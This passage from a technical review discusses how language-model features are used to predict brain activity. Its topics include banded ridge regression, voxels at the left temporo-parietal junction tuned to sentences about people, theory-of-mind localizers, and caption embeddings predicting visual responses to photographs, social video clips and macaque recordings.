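A joint model often combines a few emotion ratings with an embedding that has thousands of dimensions. A single ridge penalty λ would tend to underweight the ratings, just as it does sentence length. Banded ridge regression gives each set of features its own λ and chooses the values by cross-validation, separately for each voxel. This is equivalent to rescaling the sets before an ordinary ridge regression. *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening* uses this method to fit eight sets of language features together with features of the sound and the image on the screen.

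Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, showed that the method also selects among feature sets. If a set does not improve the predictions for a voxel, its λ becomes very large and the set effectively drops out of that voxel's model. In their example, from an earlier study, people watched films. Labels for the objects and actions in a scene predicted activity in early visual areas, which could suggest that these areas represent meaning. When the model also included features of the motion on the screen, the labels dropped out in early visual areas but not in higher ones.

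The method can handle many more sets than variance partitioning can. Dupré la Tour and colleagues analyzed responses to short films with 22 sets of features, for which a full partition would take more than four million models. They fitted a single joint model and divided its score with a formula called the product measure:

$$\tilde{R}^2_j=\frac{\sum_t \hat{y}_j(t)\left(2y(t)-\hat{y}(t)\right)}{\sum_t y(t)^2}$$

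Here *y* is the measured response with its average subtracted, *ŷ* is the joint prediction, and *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* is the part of the prediction that comes from set *j*. The values for all the sets add up to the *R*² of the joint model, so all the shared variance is divided among the sets.

How the points are divided depends on the regression method. In simulations by Dupré la Tour and colleagues, ordinary ridge regression split shared variance equally between redundant feature sets, so emotion in the example would receive 3.5 percent, its own 1 percent plus half of the shared 5. Banded ridge regression tends to give the shared part to the better set, which would bring emotion closer to 1 percent. If two sets were identical, the division could depend on a detail such as where the search for λ started. Banded ridge's separate penalties improve predictions and protect small feature sets, but they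 do not show which of two correlated properties the brain responds to.

### Stimuli that separate social content from topic

Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by changing what people hear so that social content and topic vary independently. For example, half the sentences about a hospital and half the sentences about a harbor could describe a person comforting someone, while the rest describe a person repairing a machine. Knowing the setting then gives no information about the social content, so the shared variance should be close to zero, and the joint model should explain about as much as the two separate models added together. If a voxel responds more to comforting in both settings, the setting can't explain the difference.

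Varying one dimension at a time narrows the range of content and makes the language less natural. De Heer and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are powerful tests of specific hypotheses, but object that studying many kinds of features this way takes a long series of experiments, and that isolated or artificial speech may change how people attend to it. The sentences also need to match in length and difficulty, since an embedding would reflect any difference. For some emotions, the separation is impossible in principle. For example, a writer can set jealousy in a hospital or a harbor but cannot write about it without people.

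### Features that a reader can interpret

Researchers can also replace the unlabeled numbers of an embedding with interpretable features. Benara and colleagues proposed asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each passage and using the answers as features. Lepori and colleagues tested 29 such questions, which Benara and colleagues had picked from 674 candidates. They used two language models to get three answers to each question for each sentence and averaged them, so that a passage becomes a list of 29 numbers between 0 and 1. If one question asked whether a sentence mentions someone's feelings, the weight on its answer would show whether a voxel's response rises or falls with such sentences.

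An interpretable feature can still correlate with other properties of the text. For example, sentences about feelings may contain rarer or more surprising words. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, which also uses answers to questions, therefore includes a check that adds six measures of word predictability to the baseline, among them each word's frequency and its surprisal according to GPT-2.

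A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without requiring researchers to know in advance which questions to ask. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any given word. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Lepori and colleagues found that these features predicted activity in the language network better than the 29 questions did.

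### Voxels tuned to sentences about people

Lepori and colleagues used the language model Gemma-2-2b. Their preferred sparse autoencoder turned the 2,304 activations at layer 12 into about 32,000 features, ordered from the most general to the most specific. They averaged each feature over a sentence and added the sentence's surprisal as a separate predictor to avoid confusing difficulty with content. The brain recordings came from eight people who heard 200 varied sentences in a scanner with an especially strong magnet. For each voxel, the researchers selected an average of 18 features using a regression that sets most weights to zero, then fitted the final weights with ridge regression. The predictions were about as accurate as those from the full activations.

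Earlier work on the same recordings had sorted voxels by how difficult and how abstract the sentences they respond to are, which let Lepori and colleagues check their labels. In voxels that prefer abstract sentences, the regression gave a positive weight to a feature for emotions and relationships in 144 of 160 cases and a negative weight to a feature for scenery in 156. The pattern makes sense, but the emotion feature responds to informal talk about feelings and relationships, and one of the passages that activate it most is "Yeah I'm bummed. To the max." The regression might therefore select the same feature for a voxel that prefers casual speech to formal prose.

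The people-tuned voxels came from a different group of voxels, which responded reliably but did not track difficulty or abstractness. Lepori and colleagues took 20 such voxels from each listener. The features predicted most of them poorly, but 32 formed a coherent cluster, in which the features the regression chose for one voxel also predicted the others when the weights kept the same signs. These 32 voxels responded more strongly to sentences about relationships and feelings, descriptions of people doing things, and possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their".

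Lepori and colleagues then fixed ten features from this cluster and searched another 1,490 voxels of the same kind. The ten features predicted 275 of them well. Five listeners had more than three voxels where most of the features predicted activity in the same direction as in the original cluster. Of those listeners' 178 matching voxels, 143 (80 percent) were inside a region at the left temporo-parietal junction that an earlier study had mapped with theory-of-mind tasks. Of the 86 voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs, 20 (23 percent) were inside that region. The search had no anatomical limit within the left hemisphere, so the way the researchers selected voxels did not cause this concentration.

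This is better evidence about content than a high brain score at the temporo-parietal junction would be, because it identifies a type of sentence that the voxels respond to. Lepori and colleagues also chose the voxels in a way that makes sentence difficulty and abstractness unlikely explanations. The location fits what neuroscientists know about the region from quite different tasks.

It is also uncertain how general the finding is, since only five of the eight listeners clearly showed the pattern. The analysis covered only the left hemisphere, where the position of the region varies more from person to person than on the right. Lepori and colleagues did not repeat the search for people-tuned voxels on their two other data sets, one of people reading 1,000 sentences and one of people listening to stories. They used those data sets to confirm that surprisal alone accounts for more of the response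 in frontal language regions than in temporal ones, which depend more on content.

The labels are also more reliable for groups of voxels than for single ones. Lepori and colleagues split the sentences in half and repeated the selection for voxels that prefer abstract or concrete sentences. The two feature lists for a single voxel overlapped by only about a fifth to a quarter, but counts of how often each feature appeared across many voxels agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. A regression that keeps few features will often pick one of several correlated candidates more or less by chance. The researchers also chose the features for the original cluster using all 200 sentences, including those on which they later scored the other voxels. Shared noise may therefore explain some of the agreement between neighboring voxels in one person, though it would not explain agreement between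 people.

The main open question is which aspect of sentences about people the voxels respond to. The features for relationships, people's actions and pronouns are all among the 128 most general ones in the autoencoder, so the result is no evidence that the voxels distinguish fear from anger or a kind act from a cruel one. A sentence can mention a person, describe her actions or report her beliefs, and the 200 sentences were not designed to vary these independently. Lepori and colleagues suggest using separate tasks to locate the language and theory-of-mind regions in each listener. Playing the same listeners crossed sentences, like those about the hospital and the harbor, could then show whether the voxels respond to any mention of people or to what those people think and feel.

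## Predicting the theory-of-mind network during stories

Lepori and colleagues did not use a task to locate the theory-of-mind network in their own listeners, and neither did the main studies that fit language models to story recordings. Saxe and Kanwisher published a suitable task in 2003. It takes about nine minutes in the scanner, and laboratories still use it with small changes.

### False beliefs and false photographs

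Researchers locate the theory-of-mind network by having participants read two kinds of short story. In the belief stories, someone is wrong about the world, for instance because another person moved her keys while she was out. In the photograph stories, a picture is out of date because it shows an object that is no longer there. Readers must keep an outdated version of the scene apart from the current one in both kinds, but only the belief stories involve a person who believes the outdated version. The network consists of the voxels that respond more to the belief stories than to the photograph stories.

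In a typical session, described in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, participants read 24 stories, half of each kind, for ten seconds each, and had four seconds to answer a true-or-false question after each one. In *Taking common ground into account*, the comparison between the two kinds of story showed the usual pattern of activity, with large clusters in the temporo-parietal junction on both sides, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex.

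In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) located the theory-of-mind network separately in each participant. They started with six masks that mark where responses to false beliefs usually occur, based on data from 462 other people. Within each mask, they kept the 10 percent of voxels whose response to beliefs most exceeded their response to photographs in that participant. Locating the network individually is necessary because the same coordinates can belong to different networks in different people, especially where two networks are adjacent. On average, the theory-of-mind network's left temporo-parietal region shared about 39 voxels with the language network's rear temporal region, roughly an eighth of each.

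Some of the regions the task identifies are more specific to beliefs than others. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* cites an experiment in which the medial prefrontal cortex responded as strongly to stories about a person's appearance or bodily sensations as to stories about her thoughts. The right temporo-parietal junction is the most selective part of the network, so a model's success in predicting activity there is better evidence about belief processing than its success in the medial prefrontal cortex.

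### How the network differs from the language network

The belief stories and the photograph stories also differ in wording. English often expresses a belief with one clause inside another, as in "Anna thinks that the keys are on the table", and such sentences can be harder to process. *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network* (Shain, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) examined how this affects the language network in 151 people. All of the network's core regions responded more to the belief stories, but the difference shrank by 84 percent after Shain and colleagues adjusted for surprisal and for the distance between grammatically linked words, so most of it probably reflects sentence difficulty rather than reasoning about minds.

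They also showed participants a silent film with moments likely to make viewers think about a character's mind, such as when the character wrongly believes his companion has abandoned him. Other moments showed social interaction, physical pain or purely physical events. The language network showed no special response to the moments about minds, so the remaining 16 percent of the effect in the written task is more likely to come from unmeasured differences in wording than from reasoning about beliefs.

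The results were less clear-cut at the edge of the language network. The right-hemisphere counterparts of the language regions, and the angular gyrus on both sides, responded more to beliefs than to photographs. They also responded more to the film's mental and social moments than to its physical ones, but no more to the mental moments than to the social ones. The angular gyrus borders the temporo-parietal junction, so researchers who use only anatomical landmarks could easily mistake a general social response there for a response to beliefs.

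Paunov and colleagues tested whether the two networks also differ when people follow ordinary speech and film. Of the 43 participants, between 28 and 32 heard or watched each of seven recordings, which lasted about five to seven minutes. The researchers correlated each person's activity over time in a region with the average for the other participants. The correlation is high when something in the recording drives the region in the same way in everyone. The table gives the results for the four spoken recordings as transformed correlations, which are slightly larger than ordinary ones.

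| Recording | Theory-of-mind network | Language network |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Audio play | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Conversation between two friends | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Factual text about trees | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked silent recordings about as well as it tracked speech about people. The network scored 0.47 for an animated film, 0.24 for a live-action clip and 0.21 for an animation in which geometric shapes appear to chase and rescue one another. The language network scored about 0.18 lower on average for the silent recordings than for speech about people. For the text about trees, the theory-of-mind network's score was reliable only at the left temporo-parietal junction, the region that overlaps with the language network.

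The separation is robust, although the text about trees was the only recording with little mental content, and listeners may have found it duller than the play. Fedorenko is an author of both studies, so replication by other groups would be valuable. Evidence from brain disorders also supports the separation, since some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still reason about other people's thoughts when the task uses no words.

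The language and theory-of-mind networks are separate, but their activity is partly synchronized. Paunov, Blank and Fedorenko (2019), in *Functionally distinct language and Theory of Mind networks are synchronized at rest*, found this both at rest and during language comprehension. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) treats this synchronization during stories as indirect evidence that the language system passes content to the right temporo-parietal junction and the rest of the theory-of-mind network for further processing.

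The shared timing makes encoding scores harder to interpret. If a model's features predict the language network's time course with a correlation of 0.5, and that time course correlates at 0.3 with the theory-of-mind network's, the features will predict the theory-of-mind network at about 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3) even if they carry no other relevant information. With enough data that score would be statistically significant, although the features need not contain any information about anyone's thoughts. Researchers could check for this by adding the language network's time course as a competing predictor, but if the language network passes content to the theory-of-mind network, the check would also remove some of the effect they are looking for.

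### Model fits in and around the network

Few studies have located the theory-of-mind network in each listener and then used language models to predict its activity. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* used a belief-story task to locate the temporo-parietal junction, which shows that the extra scanning is practical, but it compared film watching with navigation. For stories, the available evidence comes from whole-brain maps and from regions that overlap with the network.

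Hari and colleagues predicted components of brain activity instead of single voxels, and matched each listener's components to an atlas of brain networks. The atlas includes two divisions of the default network, much of which overlaps with the theory-of-mind network, including in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. The model's features predicted both divisions well across listeners, which Hari and colleagues suggest may reflect the integration of context while people follow a story. They did not test whether the default components respond to beliefs, or whether the model predicts them as well as it predicts the language network.

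*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across the whole cortex. Its predictions during stories were most accurate in the default network and in two networks tied to control and attention, and less accurate in the primary sensory areas. Compared with a standard language baseline, the correlation rose most in default regions on the left side, by 0.27 in a parietal parcel and by 0.17 in both a prefrontal and a temporal parcel. Two default parcels in the right temporal lobe gained 0.19 and 0.11. The parcels with the largest gains have labels such as "language comprehension" and "semantic retrieval", and the paper attributes the pattern to retrieving word meanings and integrating context. That would explain a good fit in default regions without reference to other minds.

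*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses fMRI recordings of 147 people listening to three sets of spoken stories from the public Narratives collection. It predicts brain activity from how much each word contributed to a language model's predictions. These features fitted best in early auditory cortex, at about 60 percent of the noise ceiling. The study defines regions with an anatomical atlas, so it cannot separate the theory-of-mind network from neighboring areas. It also breaks the contributions down by layer. In the model's last layer they mostly reflected word position, yet they predicted activity across much of the cortex. Features can therefore predict activity far from the auditory areas while describing very little of what happens in a story.

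None of these studies shows whether language models predict the theory-of-mind network better or worse than the language network. In the recordings of Paunov and colleagues, agreement between listeners during the story was almost the same in the two networks, so both had about the same amount of shared signal to predict. If a model scored much lower in the theory-of-mind network for this story, noisier data would be an unlikely explanation, and the model's features would probably lack something the network responds to. For the audio play, the language network had considerably more shared signal, so researchers would have to divide each score by its noise ceiling before comparing them.

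### Models trained to summarize novels

Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, compared four language models with versions further trained to summarize book chapters, using the same brain data for both. The chapters average more than 5,000 words and the summaries about 500, so a model has to work out which events matter over a long stretch of text. The brain recordings came from eight people who read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (5,176 words), one word every half second.

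Aw and Toneva held out one of the four scanning runs at a time and dropped ten images from the ends of each test run. This guards against the leakage between training and test data that inflates scores when sentences are shuffled before the split. Their main measure is how often the encoding model's prediction for 20 consecutive images is closer to the actual recording of those images than to another stretch of recording. Chance accuracy is 50%.

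All four models predicted brain activity better after the training on summaries. The gain appeared when the models received 20 to 1,000 words of context, but not when they received one to five. Better next-word prediction does not seem to explain the gain, since only one model improved at predicting words in the chapter, while two became worse and one did not change significantly. That test was small, however, because each model had only about 3,900 words of the chapter to learn the task from. A model trained to summarize news articles provides a more convincing control, and it predicted brain activity hardly better than its original version. Learning to summarize is therefore not enough, and something about long stories seems to matter.

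Aw and Toneva then compared brain images recorded while the text mentioned a character, an emotion or a movement. They sampled 160 images of each type, a little over five minutes of reading, to make the scores comparable. The models predicted the character images best. Training improved the fit for all three types, with the largest gain on character images for most of the models. Aw and Toneva conclude that the models had learned a richer representation of characters and, more generally, a deeper understanding of the text.

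The result bears on theory of mind only indirectly. The tested regions were the language network and two further areas associated with word meaning, and the gain appeared in all of them. Fits to the character images improved outside these regions too, but the study had no task to locate the theory-of-mind network, so we can't tell how much of that improvement fell inside it. The labels are also coarse, because a word such as "Draco" marks an image as a character image regardless of what anyone in the story thinks about Draco. The plot of Chapter 9 depends on a false belief, since Harry goes to the trophy room at midnight expecting a duel with Draco, who has tricked him and never meant to come. But a model could produce the gain for characters by tracking which people are in the scene, without representing Harry's mistake.

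### Belief words, characters and plot turns

Even a high score in a carefully located theory-of-mind network would not show which features of the story the prediction depends on. The passage in which Hixson fools herself on the walk home also contains words about thinking, compares two couples and ends the story. Any of these features could drive both the network's response and the model's prediction.

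Belief words are a poor guide to when people think about beliefs. Paunov and colleagues point out that a listener presumably attributes the same opinion to Alan whether the sentence is "Alan thinks that this is a nice house" or "Alan says that this is a nice house". A description of someone's actions can also prompt thoughts about their intentions without any mental vocabulary. The presence of characters is another confound, since parts of the network respond to people's appearance as well as their thoughts. A plot turn that exposes a mistake is also likely to be surprising and exciting, and the increased attention may raise activity throughout the brain.

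The overlap with general meaning also appears in summaries of many studies. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, which pools 561 brain imaging studies, cites earlier work in which the maps for theory of mind and for understanding meaning partly overlapped, including at the right temporo-parietal junction. People may need word meanings to do theory-of-mind tasks, or the sentences and stories in studies of meaning may lead people to think about minds. We can't tell from the maps alone which explanation is correct.

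A study using silent film shows that the region's response does not depend on words. Im, Shirahatti and Isik (2024), in *Early Neural Development of Social Interaction Perception*, analyzed recordings of 33 adults and 122 children who watched the animated film *Partly Cloudy* without sound. They labeled by hand, rather than with a language model, the moments when one character seems to think about another's thoughts, emotions or goals. In adults and older children, these labels predicted held-out activity in a region that combines the temporo-parietal junction with the superior temporal sulcus, even after the researchers controlled for motion, faces, social interaction, pleasantness and excitement. The labels did not predict this activity in children aged five and under.

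The labels were unreliable, because the raters agreed only 53 percent of the time. In the film, 38 percent of scenes counted as mental-state moments. If the 53 percent is a simple percentage, two people who each marked 38 percent of scenes at random would agree about as often. The labels must contain some real information, since they predicted brain activity that the model had not seen. But the low agreement shows how hard it is to say when a natural story calls for thinking about minds, and this difficulty affects any encoding study that relies on such labels.

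### An experiment with matched stories

Short stories written for the purpose could get around both the labels and the wording. Suppose Maria puts a letter in a drawer. In two versions of the story she then goes out, and in the other two she stays in the room. Her brother either moves the letter to a shelf or leaves it where it is. After a few neutral sentences, all four versions end with "Maria goes to get the letter." Maria has a false belief only if she went out and her brother moved the letter. Let *r* be a voxel's response to the final sentence. The effect of the false belief is then

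$$I=(r_{\text{out, moved}}-r_{\text{out, not moved}})-(r_{\text{in, moved}}-r_{\text{in, not moved}})$$

Static word embeddings, sentence length and the number of characters are the same for all four endings, so they predict that *I* is zero. The slow blood response to earlier sentences may spill over into the ending, but this should have little effect on *I*. Each earlier phrase appears in two of the four versions, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its contribution cancels as long as the responses add up. A language model's embedding of the last sentence can differ among the versions because it also depends on the earlier sentences.

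Researchers could fit an encoding model on ordinary stories, fix its weights, and test whether the *I* it predicts matches the measured *I* across many such sets. They would need many sets because *I* combines four noisy responses. They would also need surprisal as a separate predictor, since the ending may be less expected in some versions than in others. If the predictions were accurate at the right temporo-parietal junction and much less accurate in the language network, the model's fit at the junction would depend at least partly on which characters know what.

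In this version of the experiment, Maria has some belief about the letter in all four stories, and the theory-of-mind network responds to many kinds of mental state, so its overall response may be about the same whether she is right or wrong. The measured *I* would then be close to zero, and the model would have nothing to predict. To guard against this, the experiment could include matching stories in which an old photograph of the drawer takes Maria's place, since the network is known to respond more to beliefs than to photographs. The wording would no longer be identical, so researchers would have to adjust for sentence difficulty as Shain and colleagues did.

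## Predicting visual responses to social scenes from sentence descriptions

The people who watched *Partly Cloudy* without sound had no words to process, and a silent film has no transcript to give a language model. Researchers get around this by asking other people to describe a picture or clip in a sentence. They run the sentence through a language model and fit a regression that uses the sentence's embedding to predict the brain activity of viewers who saw the picture or clip but never read the description. For a photograph of a man handing a boy an ice cream, the regression might use the embedding of "A man gives a little boy an ice cream cone" to predict the response in a viewer's visual cortex.

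This design avoids some of the problems with stories. Each picture has one embedding and one response, so researchers don't have to align rapidly spoken or displayed words with slower brain scans. The viewers never see the sentence, so its length can't affect their visual cortex directly, although busier pictures may have longer descriptions. The drawback is that the model receives only a person's description of the picture.

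### Photographs and their captions

Much of the evidence comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, and the viewers reported whether they had seen it before. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection in which online workers wrote five captions of about eleven words for each image.

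In *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision* (2022), Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues used embeddings of these captions to explain the viewers' brain activity. They suggested that turning images into rich descriptions may be a central objective of the visual system. In the published version, *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), they switched to the language model MPNet and made the weaker claim that higher visual areas may arrive at representations that align with caption embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of each photograph's five captions to get 768 numbers, and tested the regression on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen three times. In every visual region they examined, prediction accuracy came close to the agreement between one viewer's responses and the average of the other seven.

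The researchers also used the fitted regression to predict responses to sentences that described no particular photograph. They wrote five sentences about people, such as "Man with a beard smiling at the camera", and five about places, such as "A view of a beautiful landscape". The regression predicted stronger responses to the people sentences in areas already known to be selective for faces and bodies, and to the place sentences in areas known to be selective for places. The researchers picked the sentences by hand to reproduce known results, so this checks that the method works, but the real test is its accuracy on the 515 photographs.

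They then used representational similarity analysis to find which part of the caption the predictions depend on. The embedding of the full caption matched brain activity better than a list of the objects in the picture or the caption's verbs alone did. It also did better than the nouns alone everywhere except in early visual cortex, where the brain first processes an image. The full-caption embedding also beat an average of embeddings the model computed for each word separately, so the match improves when the model processes the words together.

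The order of the words matters much less. Embeddings of scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with embeddings of the originals and matched brain responses about as well. The researchers suggest that the model can often recover the meaning of a simple caption from its words in any order, but warn that this may fail for more complex sentences. The warning is important for social content because "The woman pushes the man" and "The man pushes the woman" contain the same words. A good match to brain responses to these photographs is little evidence that the embedding distinguishes the two sentences as a viewer distinguishes the two scenes.

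This version of MPNet probably scores higher because of extra training. Its developers trained it further to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same image, partly on COCO itself. This training used no brain data, so it doesn't leak brain responses into the test, but it makes the model unusually well suited to these sentences.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the caption and the language model each contribute.

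They used 906 of the same photographs, with the original captions and five sets of captions written by AI systems that can see images. They embedded every caption with five language models trained only on text. With the original captions and one of the better language models, the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged about 0.34 in body-selective areas, 0.29 in face-selective areas and 0.32 in place-selective areas. The best machine-written captions raised these figures to 0.37, 0.31 and 0.36. These scores are not divided by a noise ceiling, and using the best layer for each voxel probably raises them a little. Features from vision models, which process the photographs themselves, predicted the responses only marginally better.

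The choice of language model affected the results more consistently than the choice of caption. Two models with further training on tasks about the meaning of whole sentences predicted brain responses better than models trained only to predict text, which fits the idea that the score depends on what the caption is about. Results were more modest in representational similarity analysis than in regression, with both caption embeddings and vision features accounting for less than half of the explainable variance in the brain's pattern of similarities.

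Bavaresco and colleagues also analyzed how the scanned viewers had arranged 100 of the photographs by similarity. Some of the caption embeddings matched these arrangements better than any of the vision features did. Language models may therefore match people's judgments of a scene better than they match the responses of visual cortex. The same gap is much wider in research on moving social scenes.

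### Three-second clips of people

Photographs leave out much of what makes a scene social, such as whether two people are moving together or one is ignoring the other. In *Hierarchical organization of social action features along the lateral visual pathway*, McMahon, Bonner and Isik (2023) collected brain responses to 250 three-second clips of people using objects alone or interacting with one another.

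Each clip shows two or more people, who interact more in some clips than in others. Four people watched the clips in a scanner. At least ten others rated each clip online on eight scales: how large the space is, how close the people are, how much they face each other, whether the action involves an object, whether they act jointly, whether they communicate, how pleasant the scene is (valence) and how intense it is (arousal).

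Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used these data to compare more than 350 models in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*. They recruited 150 people online to write one-sentence captions describing the actions and interactions in the clips, and gave the language models at least five captions per clip. The 348 image models received seven still frames from each clip, and eight video models processed the frames as a sequence. For each model, the researchers fitted a ridge regression on 200 clips and used those clips to choose the best layer. They then measured the correlation between predictions and data on the remaining 50 clips, so the choice of layer did not inflate the scores.

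Language models predicted the ratings best, making up 28 of the 30 models with the highest average over the eight scales. One of them was the version of MPNet that had predicted responses to photographs. Its predictions correlated at 0.68 with the ratings of joint action and at 0.73 with the ratings of arousal, while the highest-placed image model, CLIP, reached 0.32 and 0.39. CLIP was better at predicting whether people face each other, with a correlation of 0.78 compared with MPNet's 0.54, perhaps because people seldom mention which way someone is facing. Averaged over all models of each type, language models significantly beat both image and video models for joint action and arousal. For communication, the average difference was not significant, even though captions of people talking often contain words such as "talking".

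Garcia and colleagues then removed the nouns or the verbs from the captions, which made most of the predictions worse. Shuffling the words left the predictions intact for six of the eight ratings, so for these the models seem to rely on which words occur and hardly at all on their order. The two exceptions were the size of the space and joint action. With eight ratings and a threshold of 0.05 for each, one exception could be due to chance, but word order should matter for joint action, because the words "man", "woman", "table" and "carries" could describe two people carrying a table together or one carrying it past the other.

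### Why video models did better in the lateral stream

For brain activity, the ranking was reversed. None of the 30 models with the highest average score across regions was a language model, and no region had a language model as its best predictor. On average, language models did not outperform vision models in any region, and they did significantly worse in early visual cortex and in two regions of the ventral stream, the pathway along the underside of the brain that helps us recognize objects, faces and places.

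The lateral stream is a more recent proposal, and its regions have different preferences. The middle temporal area (MT) responds to motion, the extrastriate body area to bodies and the relations between them, and the lateral occipital cortex to objects and actions directed at them. Further forward, parts of the superior temporal sulcus respond to social interaction. The 2023 study suggests that the features become more abstract along this route. Other researchers have argued that the lateral stream serves much the same function as the ventral stream, but their evidence was responses to still images, and lateral regions respond mainly to movement.

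The table gives correlations for three sets of predictors. X3D-S, a video model, had the highest average correlation over all regions, and BEiT v2 had the highest among the image models. The last column is for features that McMahon, Bonner and Isik put together by hand.

| Region | Video model (X3D-S) | Image model (BEiT v2) | Hand-built features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT (motion) | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
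| Extrastriate body area | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Lateral occipital cortex | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Posterior superior temporal sulcus | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Anterior superior temporal sulcus | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fusiform face area (ventral) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Parahippocampal place area (ventral) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Averaged over all models of each type, video models significantly outperformed image models in MT, the body area, the lateral occipital cortex and the posterior superior temporal sulcus. The most likely reason is that video models use the order of the frames, so they can represent movement. In preliminary tests, an image model given seven frames scored almost the same as one given a single frame, so more frames do not help a model that ignores their order. A sentence can also fail to represent movement. "Two people are dancing" describes both a slow waltz and a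 fast jive, although a region that follows motion would respond very differently to the two. Training may also explain part of the video models' advantage, because only they had learned from a large collection of clips of human actions.

The advantage of video models over image models shrinks toward the front of the lateral stream. In the anterior superior temporal sulcus, the two did not differ significantly, and the hand-built features did about as well as the best networks. All the scores there are low, so the low scores of language models are part of a wider failure to predict how the brain responds to social interaction.

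Language models predict the ratings, and the ratings predict activity in these regions, yet language models predict the activity poorly. This can happen because a correlation shrinks when it passes through an intermediate step, as it does between the language and theory-of-mind networks. If the rating of joint action correlates with a voxel's response at 0.3, an embedding that predicts the rating at 0.68 would, through the rating alone, predict the voxel at only about 0.2. The correlation will be lower still if the voxel responds to the visible part of joint action, such as two bodies moving in step, while the caption describes the part that people put into words.

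The study had only four viewers and 50 test clips. A correlation measured on 50 clips has a standard error of about 0.14, so differences of a few hundredths between two single models mean little. Comparisons between whole types of model are safer, but an earlier conference abstract from the same research group had a different result. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* (McMahon, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models outperformed vision models in lateral visual cortex for three-second clips of social actions, and matched them in ventral cortex. Verbs mattered more in the lateral regions than in the ventral ones. The 2025 paper describes its models, scores and tests in detail and deserves more weight, but the reversal suggests that the ranking depends on which models the researchers include and how they fit them.

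The contrast with photographs may arise because the photographs vary more widely. They range from trains to plates of food to people playing, which captions easily distinguish, whereas all 250 clips show people doing something. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, a study of responses to scenes, found that images containing animate things contributed disproportionately to the match between vision models and the lateral region around MT. If much of a good lateral score for photographs reflects whether the picture contains people or animals, a model that captures little more than that would score lower on clips that all show people.

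### Ratings from a model that sees the clip

Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher number in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*. They used a model's reports about scenes instead of its internal activations. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, eight frames from each of 234 short movie clips and a transcript of any speech. The model rated each clip for 138 social features, such as crying, talking and feeling lonely, and they kept the 136 that human observers had found in the clips. The final ratings were averages of five rounds from GPT-4.1, a 2025 successor to GPT-4V.

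The model's ratings of the clips correlated with the average ratings of ten people at 0.74, averaged across features. A single human rater correlated with the other raters at 0.66, and two groups of five raters correlated with each other at 0.81. The model therefore predicted the average rating better than one person did, but not as well as a group of five.

The researchers then used both sets of ratings to analyze brain recordings of 97 people who had watched 96 movie clips, 87 of which the model had rated. For each feature, they turned the ratings into a predicted time course and estimated how strongly each voxel followed it, once with the human ratings and once with the model's. The two brain maps for a feature correlated at 0.92 on average. The researchers also counted how many features were associated with increased activity in each voxel. The human and model maps of these counts correlated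 at 0.95, and both covered the superior temporal sulcus, the temporo-parietal junction and other regions that respond to social scenes.

The 0.95 measures how similar two maps of the same recordings are, so it is not a brain score. It would be high even if neither set of ratings predicted much of the brain's activity, as long as the two sets were similar. Several steps in the procedure also raise it. Averaging over 97 people removes most of the noise, and the researchers smoothed the recordings over several millimeters, which makes neighboring voxels alike in both maps. They fitted each feature separately, without variance partitioning, so a voxel that responds to any scene with people in it could count toward dozens of features.

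The agreement also varies a good deal between features. For feeling lonely, only 4 percent of the voxels that passed the strict threshold with the model's ratings also passed it with human ratings, compared with 73 percent for the average feature. Harassing someone, ignoring someone and being physically aggressive were among the six features whose maps agreed least. The model's ratings of these features were also less reliable than those of a single human observer.

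The result is useful for neuroscience because rating these clips and stills from them took people about 1,100 hours. It also agrees with Garcia and colleagues' finding that language models can come close to people's ratings of social scenes.

### The same pictures shown to macaques

One explanation for why caption embeddings predict activity in visual cortex is that language has shaped human vision. People spend their lives naming and describing what they see, and their visual system might have adapted to this. In *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025), Conwell, McMahon and colleagues tested this explanation on monkeys, which have no language. If it were correct, caption embeddings should fail to predict the monkeys' visual responses.

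The researchers used 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, recordings from four of its human viewers, and recordings from electrodes implanted in six rhesus and pig-tailed macaques. Five of the animals had electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area similar to the human ventral regions, and one had them in the primary visual cortex. The macaques saw each photograph for 150 milliseconds at a time. The researchers predicted the human and macaque responses with 13 vision models, which received the photographs, and 16 language models, which received the average embedding of each photograph's five captions. They also tested models trained on both images and text, which did about as well as the vision models.

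| Brain area | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human, high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, high-level visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 |
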